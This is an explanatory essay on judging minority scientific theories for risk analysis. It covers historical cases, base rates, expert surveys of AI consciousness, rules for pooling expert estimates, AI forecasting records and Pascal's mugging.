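The minority of AI researchers who favored neural networks turned out to be largely right. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of such units cannot learn some very simple rules, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody had a good way to train them, and most researchers turned to programs with hand-written rules.

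A practical method for training neural networks became widely known in 1986, and by the late 1990s banks were using these networks to read cheques. Most researchers still preferred other methods. They objected that neural networks needed too much data, could get stuck on poor solutions, and were not guaranteed to work on new examples.

The deciding test was a 2012 contest in recognising photographs. With five guesses per image, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed the right label on 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks, more than half a century after the perceptron.

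An even smaller group believed that networks would keep improving, perhaps to human ability, if people simply made them larger and trained them on more data with more computing power. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Kaplan showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and computing power increase. Yet only 17% of the language-processing researchers surveyed by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2022 agreed that scaling up would solve practically any important problem in their field.

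Four years later a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so most researchers clearly underestimated scale. But nobody has shown that scale alone suffices, because much of the recent progress came from better data and from training models to reason. As with drift, the part of the theory that proved right was narrower than its boldest supporters had claimed, but it was the part that mattered for risk. An analyst in 2010 who ignored the scaling view because few experts held it would have badly underestimated how capable AI would soon become.

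### Which early signs told them apart

A rough scoring of the seven cases, as they stood shortly before their deciding tests, looks like this:

| Theory | Independent lines of evidence | Sceptics reproduced the effect | Effect held up under better measurement | Accepted mechanism | Cheap decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Bacterial ulcers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
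| Prions | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Neural networks | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| N-rays | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Polywater | No | Yes | No | Proposed | Yes |
| Cold fusion | No | Mostly no | No | No | Yes |

Independent evidence best distinguishes the minority theories that were later accepted from those that were rejected, but it can be hard to recognise. The number of lines of evidence matters less than whether a single mistake could explain them all. Polywater seemed well supported because its freezing point, boiling point, viscosity and spectrum differed from those of ordinary water. But these measurements all came from the same few dirty tubes, and dissolved impurities can change all four properties at once. Wegener's evidence for continental drift came from fossils, rocks and ancient climates, and a mistake about reptile fossils would not have produced false signs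 of glaciers.

Replication by sceptics would have exposed N-rays and cold fusion, but polywater passed this test because laboratories that repeated the work in good faith also reproduced the contamination. A successful replication shows that other people can get the same observation, but the explanation can still be completely wrong. Nobody could rerun continental drift as an experiment. The closest equivalent to replication by sceptics was that some of the clearest magnetic stripes came from the Lamont Geological Observatory near New York, where many of the leading scientists had rejected drift.

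Failed replications can also mislead. Suppose a competent laboratory would detect a real effect four times out of five and would never report a false one. Five laboratories would all miss a real effect only once in 3,125 times, so five failures would divide the odds that the effect is real by 3,125. But Michael McKubre and colleagues, who ran many cold fusion experiments in the 1990s, detected extra heat only when the palladium held more than a certain amount of deuterium, a state that Discover describes as unstable and hard to maintain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a real effect needs conditions that none of the five laboratories reached. Their failures then divide the odds by only about ten, and further failures under the same conditions hardly lower them. Someone has to test the disputed conditions, as the Google-funded team wanted to do.

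The evidence for N-rays and polywater disappeared when measurements improved. The evidence that a protein causes scrapie grew stronger, because purer samples of the protein were more infectious, and neural networks improved with more data and faster chips. An effect can shrink and still be real. Estimates of the speed of continental drift fell a hundredfold, but the continents do move. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers, and the typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 even though about half of the papers replicated. An effect that keeps falling towards zero is a warning sign, but some shrinkage is normal because researchers are more likely to publish a result when chance has made it look large.

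A known mechanism was the least reliable sign. Continental drift had no accepted mechanism for decades, although by about 1930 Arthur Holmes had suggested slow currents in the hot rock under the crust, which is close to the modern explanation. Polywater had a mechanism, a molecular structure that theorists calculated would hold it together. A mechanism makes a theory easier to test, but these cases give little reason to think it makes the theory more likely to be true.

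An effect that nobody can explain, however, is different from one that contradicts good measurements. Jeffreys showed that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents, which left open the possibility of some other force. Cold fusion, by contrast, conflicted with decades of data on how often nuclei fuse and what they release when they do.

How easy a theory was to test mainly affected how long the dispute over it lasted. N-rays took about 18 months to discredit and cold fusion took less than a year, while continental drift, prions and neural networks needed ocean surveys, difficult biochemistry or computers that didn't exist yet. So how long a theory has been in the minority is informative only if people could have tested it. A theory that has gone years without passing an easy test deserves a lower credence. Orch OR's claim about gravity has no easy test because no laboratory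 can yet isolate a heavy enough mirror, and the lack of confirmation is therefore weak evidence against it.

These signs come from seven cases with known outcomes. It's easy to find signs that fit seven outcomes after the fact, so these might be much less reliable for theories that are still in dispute.

### Why famous successes are not a base rate

The first six theories are a deliberate mix of three that turned out right and three that turned out wrong, so they don't show how often minority theories succeed. Working out that base rate requires counting the failures, and most failures, unlike N-rays, never become famous. Geology textbooks cover Wegener, for example, but hardly anyone remembers the many people who proposed wrong theories of the Earth in the same decades.

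The same problem affects research on Nobel Prizes. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) collects accounts of 19 future laureates whose discoveries other scientists resisted and 24 who had trouble with journal editors or referees. Both *Nature* and *Science* rejected an early paper on the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard way to copy DNA. In 1980 reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health turned down Mario Capecchi's plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. When he applied again four years later with good evidence, they replied that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice.

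Some of the rejections had more ordinary causes. *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's paper on how cells release energy because it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. One of Robert Laughlin's papers contained mistakes. Campanario warns that the sample was not systematic and that the results don't apply to all laureates.

Even a complete list of great discoveries would show only how often they met resistance, while a risk analyst needs to know how likely a theory that meets resistance is to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 new theories are right, and that half of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones meet resistance. Then 8,960 theories meet resistance, and 50 of those, or about 0.6%, are right. In this example, a theory that meets resistance is less likely to be right than new theories overall, of which 1% are right.

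### Studies that count the failures

A few studies start from a full set of cases rather than only the successes. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, traced the citations of 450,000 papers indexed in 1980. Only 60 of them, or 1.3 in 10,000, were rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next 15.

That count misses anything that took longer, as continental drift did. It also depends on the cutoff the researchers choose for late recognition. Pacific Standard's *The Sleeping Beauties of Science* quotes a 2015 analysis that found no natural gap between late-recognised papers and the rest, only a continuous spread with extreme cases. Garfield's first paper on delayed recognition, from 1980, is itself an awkward case. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) found that other people had cited it only ten times by 2004, and that interest picked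 up from 2007.

Journal rejections offer another way to measure how often experts turn down work that later becomes influential. Kyle Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 articles submitted to three leading medical journals, as Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports. The 62 articles that the journals accepted had more citations on average than the rejected articles that appeared elsewhere, but the 14 most cited articles were all among the 946 rejections. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* also found that editors are right on average. Rejected manuscripts later drew about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. Both findings suggest that expert rejection is real evidence against a paper but a poor way to rule out the rare very important one. However, citations measure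 influence, and an influential paper can be wrong.

Replication projects come closer to measuring whether findings are true. In some of them, researchers trade contracts that pay out only if a finding replicates, so the price is a forecast of whether it will. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) combined four of these projects, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets predicted the right result 73% of the time, but they were too optimistic. The average price implied a 63% chance of replication, and only 49% of the findings replicated.

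The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports success rates of up to 76% for forecasts from structured group discussions and up to 78% for another set of prediction markets. New results seem harder to forecast. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found that markets and surveys did poorly on 22 new hypotheses. Minority theories are usually more like those hypotheses than like a published experiment that someone is about to repeat.

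Anna Dreber and colleagues used market prices to estimate how likely psychology hypotheses were to be true before anyone tested them, and the median was 9%. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. It raises the odds from 9:91 to 144:91, or a probability of about 61%, which is reasonably close to the share of findings that replicate, though somewhat above it. In a blog post on the study, *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to treating hypotheses as simply true or false. Many effects are real but tiny, or appear only in some circumstances, so the 9% depends on what counts as true.

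An analyst could take any of these figures as the starting credence in a minority theory. If the baseline risk is 5% and the theory implies a 90% risk, the choice of reference class makes a very large difference:

| Reference class | Share that succeeded | Averaged estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 1980 that became highly cited after early neglect | 0.013% | 5.01% |
| Articles rejected by three medical journals that became the 14 most cited | 1.5% | 6.3% |
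| Psychology hypotheses before testing | 9% | 12.7% |
| Published social-science papers that replicated | 49% | 47% |

None of these classes fits a theory like Orch OR or a sudden jump in AI ability. The first includes hundreds of thousands of routine papers that didn't challenge any accepted view. The last contains only results that had already passed a statistical test, and most of them didn't conflict with established science. The right class would be worked-out theories that a small share of experts accept, with each theory followed for several decades, but nobody seems to have counted those. Until someone does, starting credences of 0.1% and 10% are both defensible, and an analyst should show the estimate that results from each.

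Strong evidence would make the starting probability less important, but weak evidence leaves two different starting probabilities almost as far apart in relative terms. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises 0.1% to about 0.4% and 10% to about 31%. In the earlier Orch OR example, proof that microtubules play a role in anaesthesia would have a likelihood ratio of at most 4.

### The argument from past revolutions

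Some philosophers think that history should lower confidence in mainstream theories too. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed past theories that had explained or predicted a lot but turned out to be false, such as the theories that heat is a fluid and that light travels through an invisible ether. He argued that because so many successful theories were false, the success of today's theories is poor evidence that they are true.

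Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence just as well as the theory they accepted, and that later scientists adopted some of those alternatives. He sees no reason to think that scientists today are any better at thinking of all the alternatives.

Laudan's list of successful theories that were later rejected leaves out the theories that survived, just as a list of Nobel laureates who met resistance leaves out the scientists who met resistance and were wrong. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach has pointed out that most scientific work is recent, because science has grown so fast, and that the best theories of recent decades have been fairly stable. A false theory can also remain accurate enough for most purposes. Engineers still plan space flights mainly with Newton's laws, although Einstein's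 theory replaced Newton's a century ago. A risk analyst needs to know whether the prediction behind an estimate would survive a change of theory, and it often would.

Even if Laudan is right, an error in the mainstream view isn't evidence for any particular rival. Anyone who distrusted Kelvin's age of the Earth in 1890 was right, but nobody could have named radioactivity as the reason. When geologists began to doubt in the 1950s that the continents were fixed, not all of them turned to continental drift. Bruce Heezen, who helped to map the rift along the middle of the Atlantic, thought that the Earth was expanding.

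An analyst can allow for this with a catch-all hypothesis, which is credence reserved for the possibility that nobody has thought of the true theory yet. Suppose the analyst gives 90% to the mainstream view, 2% to a minority theory and 8% to the catch-all, then lowers the mainstream view to 70% because of Laudan's argument. Dividing the freed 20 points between the other two in proportion to their current credences would raise the minority theory to 6%. But if Stanford is right that the eventual replacement is often something nobody has imagined, most of the 20 points should go to the catch-all, and the minority theory might rise only to 3%. If the risk is 90% under the minority theory and 5% otherwise, the averaged estimate is 10.1% in the first case and about 7.6% in the second.

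Both figures assume that the risk under the catch-all equals the baseline. No one can calculate the risk under a theory that doesn't exist yet, and such a theory could make AI more or less dangerous, so the assumption is a reasonable guess when the baseline is 5%. It would be a poor guess for a collider with a baseline risk of one in a billion, because an unknown theory could raise that risk far more than it could lower it.

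## Asking experts how plausible each theory is

Historical success rates can justify a starting credence of either 0.1% or 10%, so an analyst might hope to get a better estimate by asking experts. Consciousness researchers have answered such questions several times. Their answers depend a lot on how the question is worded and who is asked, and someone still has to combine them into one number.

### A vote on which theories are promising

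*An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who attended the 2018 or 2019 meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. It analyses the answers of 166 consciousness researchers, who used a five-point scale to say whether each of ten theories was promising. 14.3% called quantum theories promising, and 53.9% said they were not.

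The 14.3% for quantum theories can't be a credence, because respondents could approve of as many theories as they liked, and the shares for the ten theories add up to about 351%. The survey also left "promising" undefined, so some respondents may have meant that a theory already explains a lot, and others that it might do so one day. Predictive processing got the highest share, 61.3%, although hardly anyone had yet developed it into a theory of consciousness. Francken and colleagues suggest that newer theories may look more promising because nobody has tested them as hard. Two researchers who both gave quantum theories a 2% chance could easily have answered differently, one withholding approval because 2% is low and the other approving because success would matter so much.

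A low approval rate also doesn't show whether experts reject a theory or just don't know it. Microconsciousness theory, which says the brain produces many small experiences instead of a single one, got 14.4% approval, almost the same as quantum theories. But far more respondents were neutral about it, probably because they didn't know it well. Most respondents had an opinion about quantum theories, usually a negative one.

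The choice of conference also affects the results. Most of the respondents were neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers, and about 39% were graduate students. Few of them could check a calculation of how long a superposition lasts in warm protein. A physicist could check it, but might know very little about anaesthesia. Hameroff helped to found a different series of consciousness conferences in Tucson in 1994, and quantum theories have always had a place there, so the same question would probably get a more favourable answer at those conferences.

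The survey doesn't show such an effect. Researchers who filled it in without attending either meeting gave similar average answers to those who attended, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 across 54 questions. But that correlation could stay high even if the two groups disagreed sharply about one theory. Everyone had also chosen to take part, and the survey was publicized mainly to people at the conference.

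### Thirteen views and 206 indicators

In January 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, which uses experts' ratings of theories as weights. The model covers 13 views of consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, on which a system is conscious if it makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. Others are informal, such as the view that something is probably conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person. The model works in four steps:

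1. The model uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself differently from other things. Experts estimate the probability that the system has each one, but the developers fill in obvious answers themselves, such as whether it is made of carbon compounds.
2. The indicators count for or against 20 broader features, such as attention and intelligence.
3. For each view, the model starts with a 1/6 probability that the system is conscious. It then raises or lowers this figure according to the features that matter on that view.
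4. The model pools the 13 results, giving more weight to the views that experts find more plausible.

Sixteen experts supplied the indicators for the language models of 2024, though only six answered every question. The estimated probability that the models were conscious ranged from 2%, on the view that consciousness needs broad similarity to living things, to 57%, on the view that it comes with complex thinking. The pooled estimate was 8%, both with equal weights for all 13 views and with weights from a separate group of 13 consciousness experts. Chickens got 47% with equal weights and 49% with expert weights, and humans got 85% with both. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 0.6%.

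The model's developers decline to endorse the 8% because it depends on the starting probability of 1/6, which they chose partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. They have more confidence in the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence and is 0.43 for the 2024 language models, compared with 4.6 for chickens. An analyst who thinks 1/6 is far too high can start from 1% and apply the same ratio to get about 0.43%.

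The 8% is also the median of many runs of the model pooled across the 13 views, rather than an average over the views. The published results include one view at 57%, three more above 16.7% and none below 2%, so the mean of the 13 would be at least 9.6%. The gap is small here, but it shows that the choice between a mean and a median affects even a result that seems stable.

*The Economist* used the model in August 2026 for an article about consciousness in language models. That analysis used the same indicators but newer data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version of the model, so its results are not directly comparable with the 8%.

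### Why the experts' weights made no difference

Each expert rated each view's plausibility from 0 to 10, and the developers turned the average ratings into weights. The highest average was 5.9, for the view that consciousness needs human-like information processing, and the lowest was 1.7, for theories that attribute consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic fields. The weights ranged only from about 3% to 11%; equal weights would have been 7.7% each. The biological view, one of the most highly rated, got about three times the weight of the electromagnetic theories, even though five of the 13 experts rated those theories zero.

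The experts disagreed much more than these averages suggest. One gave the information-processing view 10 and the biological view 0, while another gave them 0 and 9. Across the whole group, the two views had nearly the same average scores, 5.9 and 5.5. But an expert who believed only the biological view would put the language models at 2%, and one who believed only the complexity view would put them at 57%.

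Chandaria and colleagues' model allows for this kind of commitment. It sorts theories by the level of description they treat as decisive, from outward behaviour through computation to a living body in its environment, and users can put most of their credence on one level. This is one reason its results for language models varied so widely while the pooled figure in the Rethink Priorities model hardly moved. An analyst who saw only the two matching 8% figures might not realise that the choice of theory matters a great deal.

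### Do rating scales inflate minority theories?

A scale from 0 to 10 can't express very small probabilities. An expert who thinks a theory has a one in a million chance of being right can give it 0, which rules it out, or 1, which is far too high. If a new theory's average score were 1, it would get about 1.8% of the total weight. This matters most when the baseline risk is low and the theory implies a high one. If the baseline risk is 0.1% and the theory implies a 90% risk, the averaged estimate rises to about 1.7%, or 17 times the baseline.

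A reader raised this objection in the comments on *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways*, an online summary of the work, and illustrated it with gravity. Suppose seven-year-olds were asked whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance. If 60% picked the right answer, the 2nd, and 20% picked each of the others, the average would be about the 45th power, which is absurd. The children would have chosen without knowing what each answer implied. Experts who rate theories can make the same mistake if they don't see how their ratings will affect the final estimate. The reader suggested a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1.

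The developers replied that experts had found the simple question easy to answer, and that hardly anyone had rated a view at zero. Their table of results doesn't fit the second point very well, since 21 of the 163 ratings, about one in eight, are zeros, and seven of the 13 experts gave at least one zero. The developers also said, correctly, that weighted and unweighted results were surprisingly similar, but a scale that keeps all the weights close together would produce the same similarity.

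Some inflation may be reasonable. An expert who gives a theory one chance in a million is probably overconfident, for the same reason that a collider safety report is, since the expert's argument against the theory might be wrong. But a rating scale corrects for this poorly. It raises the weight of every weak theory on the list by about the same amount, so their total weight depends on how finely someone divides the list. Five variants of a quantum theory, each with an average rating of 1, would together get over 8% of the weight, while a single entry for all of them would get 1.8%.

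Researchers can avoid having to convert ratings into probabilities by asking experts for probabilities directly. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year's research, describes a survey in which most experts gave at least a 4.5% probability that conscious AI already existed in 2025. That figure doesn't show which theories the experts had in mind, so an analyst who lowered it to allow for Orch OR might double-count a doubt the experts had already included. A better survey would list the theories along with a "none of these" option and ask experts to give each a probability, with the total adding up to 100%.

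### The theories that are not on the list

The Rethink Priorities model has no such line and includes no quantum theory. Its developers tried to include most views that are well represented among researchers, and views held by other people whose opinions about AI will matter. They list quantum theories, panpsychism and several others as possible additions, but give no separate reason for leaving quantum theories out.

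Adding a quantum theory would change the result little. If experts rated it as they rated the electromagnetic theories, it would get about 3% of the weight. Even if it implied that no ordinary computer is conscious, adding it would lower the 8% only to about 7.8%, assuming the 8% is a weighted average.

The developers considered a catch-all hypothesis to cover theories that nobody has developed yet. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* calls it troubling that the true theory may be one of these. But the developers didn't know how much credence to reserve for the hypothesis, or what an unknown theory would imply about any particular system. They also thought that the more general views could stand in for many unknown theories. Someone who doesn't know what consciousness requires might reasonably look for overall similarity to creatures that have it.

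These are fair reasons, but leaving out the catch-all has the same effect as assuming that the unknown theories agree, on average, with the known ones. If an analyst reserves 20% for unknown theories and keeps the probability under them at the starting figure of 1/6, the estimate rises from 8% to 9.7%. If the analyst expects them to resemble the biological view and uses its figure of 2%, the estimate falls to 6.8%.

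One commenter on the online summary thought current theories of consciousness are so poor that the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind. The developers replied that the model could include this attitude as another view, on which every feature is only very weak evidence. Such a view would work quite well as a catch-all, because its result would always stay close to the starting figure. It would also make the starting figure matter even more.

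### Three ways to combine ten answers

Even if every expert gives a good probability, the rule for combining them can matter more than the probabilities themselves. Suppose nine experts give a theory a probability of 0.1% and one gives it 90%. The mean is 9.1% and the median is 0.1%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 0.25%. It converts each probability to odds, takes the tenth root of their product, and converts the result back to a probability.

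If the baseline risk is 5% and the theory implies a 90% risk, these credences produce estimates of 12.7%, 5.2% and 5.1%. The rules diverge even more if a larger minority accepts the theory:

| Experts at 90% (the rest at 0.1%) | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 9.1% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 10 | 36% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 10 | 54% | 19% | 90% |

The mean makes sense if the analyst thinks that one of the ten experts is right but can't tell which. Each expert then has a one in ten chance of being right, and taking the mean is the same as averaging over theories. But a single expert who is certain of a theory keeps the mean at 10% or more, whatever the other nine think. If that expert invented the theory, the mean may reflect little more than the inventor's confidence in it.

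The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have each seen some of the evidence and expressed its strength in their odds. It also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before pooling or the analyst updates the pooled figure, provided everyone agrees on the evidence's likelihood ratio. If that ratio is 10, the geometric rule gives 2.4% either way. With the ordinary mean, updating the pooled 9.1% gives 50%, but asking all ten experts to update and then taking the mean gives only 10.8%.

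The 50% may be correct. If the experts represent rival theories, the evidence also favours the expert who most expected it, who should therefore now get more weight. Taking a new mean with equal weights ignores this.

The geometric rule has a serious weakness with minority theories, because it is very sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. If the nine sceptics say 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the pooled figure falls from 0.25% to 0.004%, while the mean stays at about 9%. Few people can tell a credence of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. A single answer of exactly zero also makes the pooled odds zero, so the five zeros for electromagnetic theories would have removed them from the Rethink Priorities model.

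The median of the experts' estimates is a good summary of what a typical expert thinks, and one expert who misread the question or wants to manipulate the result can't change it much. But it can stay low even when four experts out of ten are almost sure a theory is true, so it is a bad way to decide how much weight a minority theory deserves.

The right rule depends partly on how the probability will be used. One of the model's developers, replying to a comment, described a tension between producing probabilities they think are right and producing ones that could serve as a consensus. A group that has to agree on a policy might accept a compromise figure that no member believes, but an analyst who wants the most accurate credence has less reason to accept one.

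### Experts with rival models

The climate scientist David Keith argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that analysts often shouldn't combine them. Keith and Granger Morgan had interviewed 16 climate experts, one of whom expected far less warming than the others and was very sure of it. Averaging is reasonable when experts use the same model and disagree about a measurement, but when they disagree about how the climate works, the average may be a value that every one of their models rules out. Keith also pointed out that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. Experts who learned the same theory from the same teachers, for example, don't provide independent evidence for it.

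Keith's alternative was to work out the decision separately under each expert's view. If all the views lead to the same decision, pooling them is unnecessary. If they lead to different decisions, decision-makers should know that the choice depends on an unsettled scientific question, which a pooled number would hide.

This is good advice for publishing results, and the IPCC did something similar when it kept ice-cliff collapse apart from its main projections. But decisions still require weights, because an engineer has to build the sea wall to one height, and any height implies some view of how likely the ice cliffs are to collapse.

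Weights don't have to come from a head count. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that scores experts on questions with known answers:

1. The analyst collects perhaps 10 to 20 questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
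3. The analyst checks how often the ranges contain the truth. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about twice.
4. Experts get more weight if their ranges are both accurate and narrow. Those with very poor accuracy get none.

Most experts do badly on these tests, usually because their ranges are too narrow. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the method in 2019 with 22 ice-sheet specialists. For very high warming, the weighted 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 included rises of more than 2 metres. An ice specialist who knows how fast a glacier has been thinning probably also knows something useful about how fast it will thin.

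Test questions are much harder to find for fundamental theories. Suppose two experts each give many theories a 1% chance of being right, and 1% of the first expert's theories are right but 5% of the second's are. If 20 of each expert's theories were settled, the chance that all 20 turned out wrong would be 82% for the first expert and 36% for the second. So even 20 rejections out of 20 would favour the first expert by a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. Settling a theory can also take decades. The disputes over continental drift and prions, for example, took about half a century each. Theories of consciousness might never be settled, since nobody can check whether a chicken is conscious.

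### Who has been right about AI

AI forecasts can be checked much sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks of several catastrophes and spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The discussions barely narrowed the gap.

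The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines. By the summer of 2025 AI had reached four milestones that most participants thought unlikely:

| Milestone reached by mid-2025 | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The level reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The level reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
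| The level reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results aren't independent, because AI improved faster than expected and this one surprise affected every row. Together they are probably not much stronger evidence than a single row, which would favour the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the ratios as if the rows were independent would give a factor of about 65. Across all the questions that had come due, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

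The same institute started a larger panel in 2025 that repeatedly questions several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about AI. Repetition helps because it shows whether people correct themselves after a surprise.

In the tournament, people who expected rapid progress were in the minority, and they have earned more weight on the pace of AI, though how much more is less clear. A company head who needs investors has a reason to predict fast progress whether or not it is coming, and someone who always predicts it will look wise whenever it happens. Forecasters who also correctly predicted what AI would *not* yet be able to do deserve more trust than those who only predicted fast progress.

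Their correct forecasts of test scores are relevant to whether growth will stay fast, but much less relevant to whether the trend will suddenly break, because none of those forecasts depended on a break.

A good forecasting record is even less relevant to judging a theory such as Orch OR. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that usually resolve within about a year, which gives them feedback they can use to improve. They can also often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. Someone judging a theory of consciousness has no agreed base rate and may never get feedback.

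Forecasting tournaments also hardly test the skill needed to judge minority theories, which is telling one small probability from another. Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. Moving from 60% to 70% on an event that does happen improves the score about 700 times as much. A forecaster could therefore win a tournament while giving 1% to every event whose probability was really 0.1%. If a theory is alarming and the baseline risk is low, that error could multiply the estimated risk by almost ten.

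Experts may be more useful if analysts ask them what a theory predicts, since those answers can be checked within a few years. In a study published in 2025, supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory wrote down in advance what brain activity each theory predicted. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts work together. The researchers then tested 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both theories.

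Analysts could ask for the same commitment on Orch OR. For example, Ma and Wang have proposed testing whether stronger anaesthetics suppress quantum signals in microtubules more than weaker ones do. If the theory's supporters gave a positive result an 80% probability and its critics gave it 5%, the likelihood ratio would be 16. A positive result would then raise a 1% credence to about 14%, using numbers both sides had accepted before the experiment.

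## Deciding what to do about a theory that is probably false

Even if supporters and critics agreed on how probable a theory is, they would still need a rule for deciding what to do. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This rule causes no problems in most everyday decisions, but philosophers test it on cases that combine a tiny probability with an enormous payoff.

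### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger without a gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to repay ten times its contents the next day, then 2,000 times. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is less likely to keep a larger promise. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 happy days, while the wallet is worth only one happy day to him. Pascal hands over the wallet because he always maximises expected value.

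A lower credence wouldn't protect Pascal for long, because the mugger could name a bigger number. Yudkowsky, who named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), pointed out that a few symbols can describe a number too long to write out with all the atoms in the known universe. Anyone who bases a credence on how simple a claim is to state therefore can't lower it fast enough to offset the larger numbers.

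A minority theory can put people in Pascal's position, where they are asked to make sacrifices now to prevent a huge harm that they think is unlikely. Refusing every such request is harder to justify than it looks. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives 100 years with a chance 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking, but after 50,000 swaps the chance that the ticket works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies at once.

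Beckstead and Thomas prove that every rule for choosing between risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that someone following it would give up any certain good for a minute chance of something big enough. It may be timid, meaning that they would at some point refuse a very slightly lower chance of success, however much the payoff grew. Or it may rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

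Maximizing expected value is reckless unless there is a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. If infinite payoffs are possible, a reckless rule ranks any chance of one, however small, above any guaranteed finite payoff. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that this would commit people to constantly searching for tiny differences in the chance of infinite value.

### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

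Pascal could keep his wallet by ignoring very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, Buffon put the limit at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and Condorcet put it at 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, as Kosonen recounts in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Monton's limit is only just high enough to stop Bostrom's mugger, because Pascal would still have lost his wallet if he had put the chance of the mugger keeping his promise at 1 in a quadrillion.

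Small risks add up, so Buffon's limit can mislead. A person who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within the year. People can also dismiss a large risk by dividing it into parts that each fall below the limit. The chance that a pandemic causes human extinction this century may be well above the limit, but Kosonen notes that the chance of this happening in one particular hour of January 2055 is far below it. The same is true of every other hour.

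Tail discounting ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best, then ignores the extreme outcomes at each end, up to a threshold probability, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of division, because splitting an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't move it along the ranking. The mugger's offer is at the top end, so it is ignored. Human extinction might still count, even if it were very unlikely. Kosonen thinks that worse outcomes, such as a future with more suffering than happiness, are probable enough to fill the ignored part of the bottom end.

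The drawback of tail discounting is erratic behaviour near the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a slightly smaller chance that everyone suffers for a year counts as no worse than a slightly larger chance that one person suffers for an hour.

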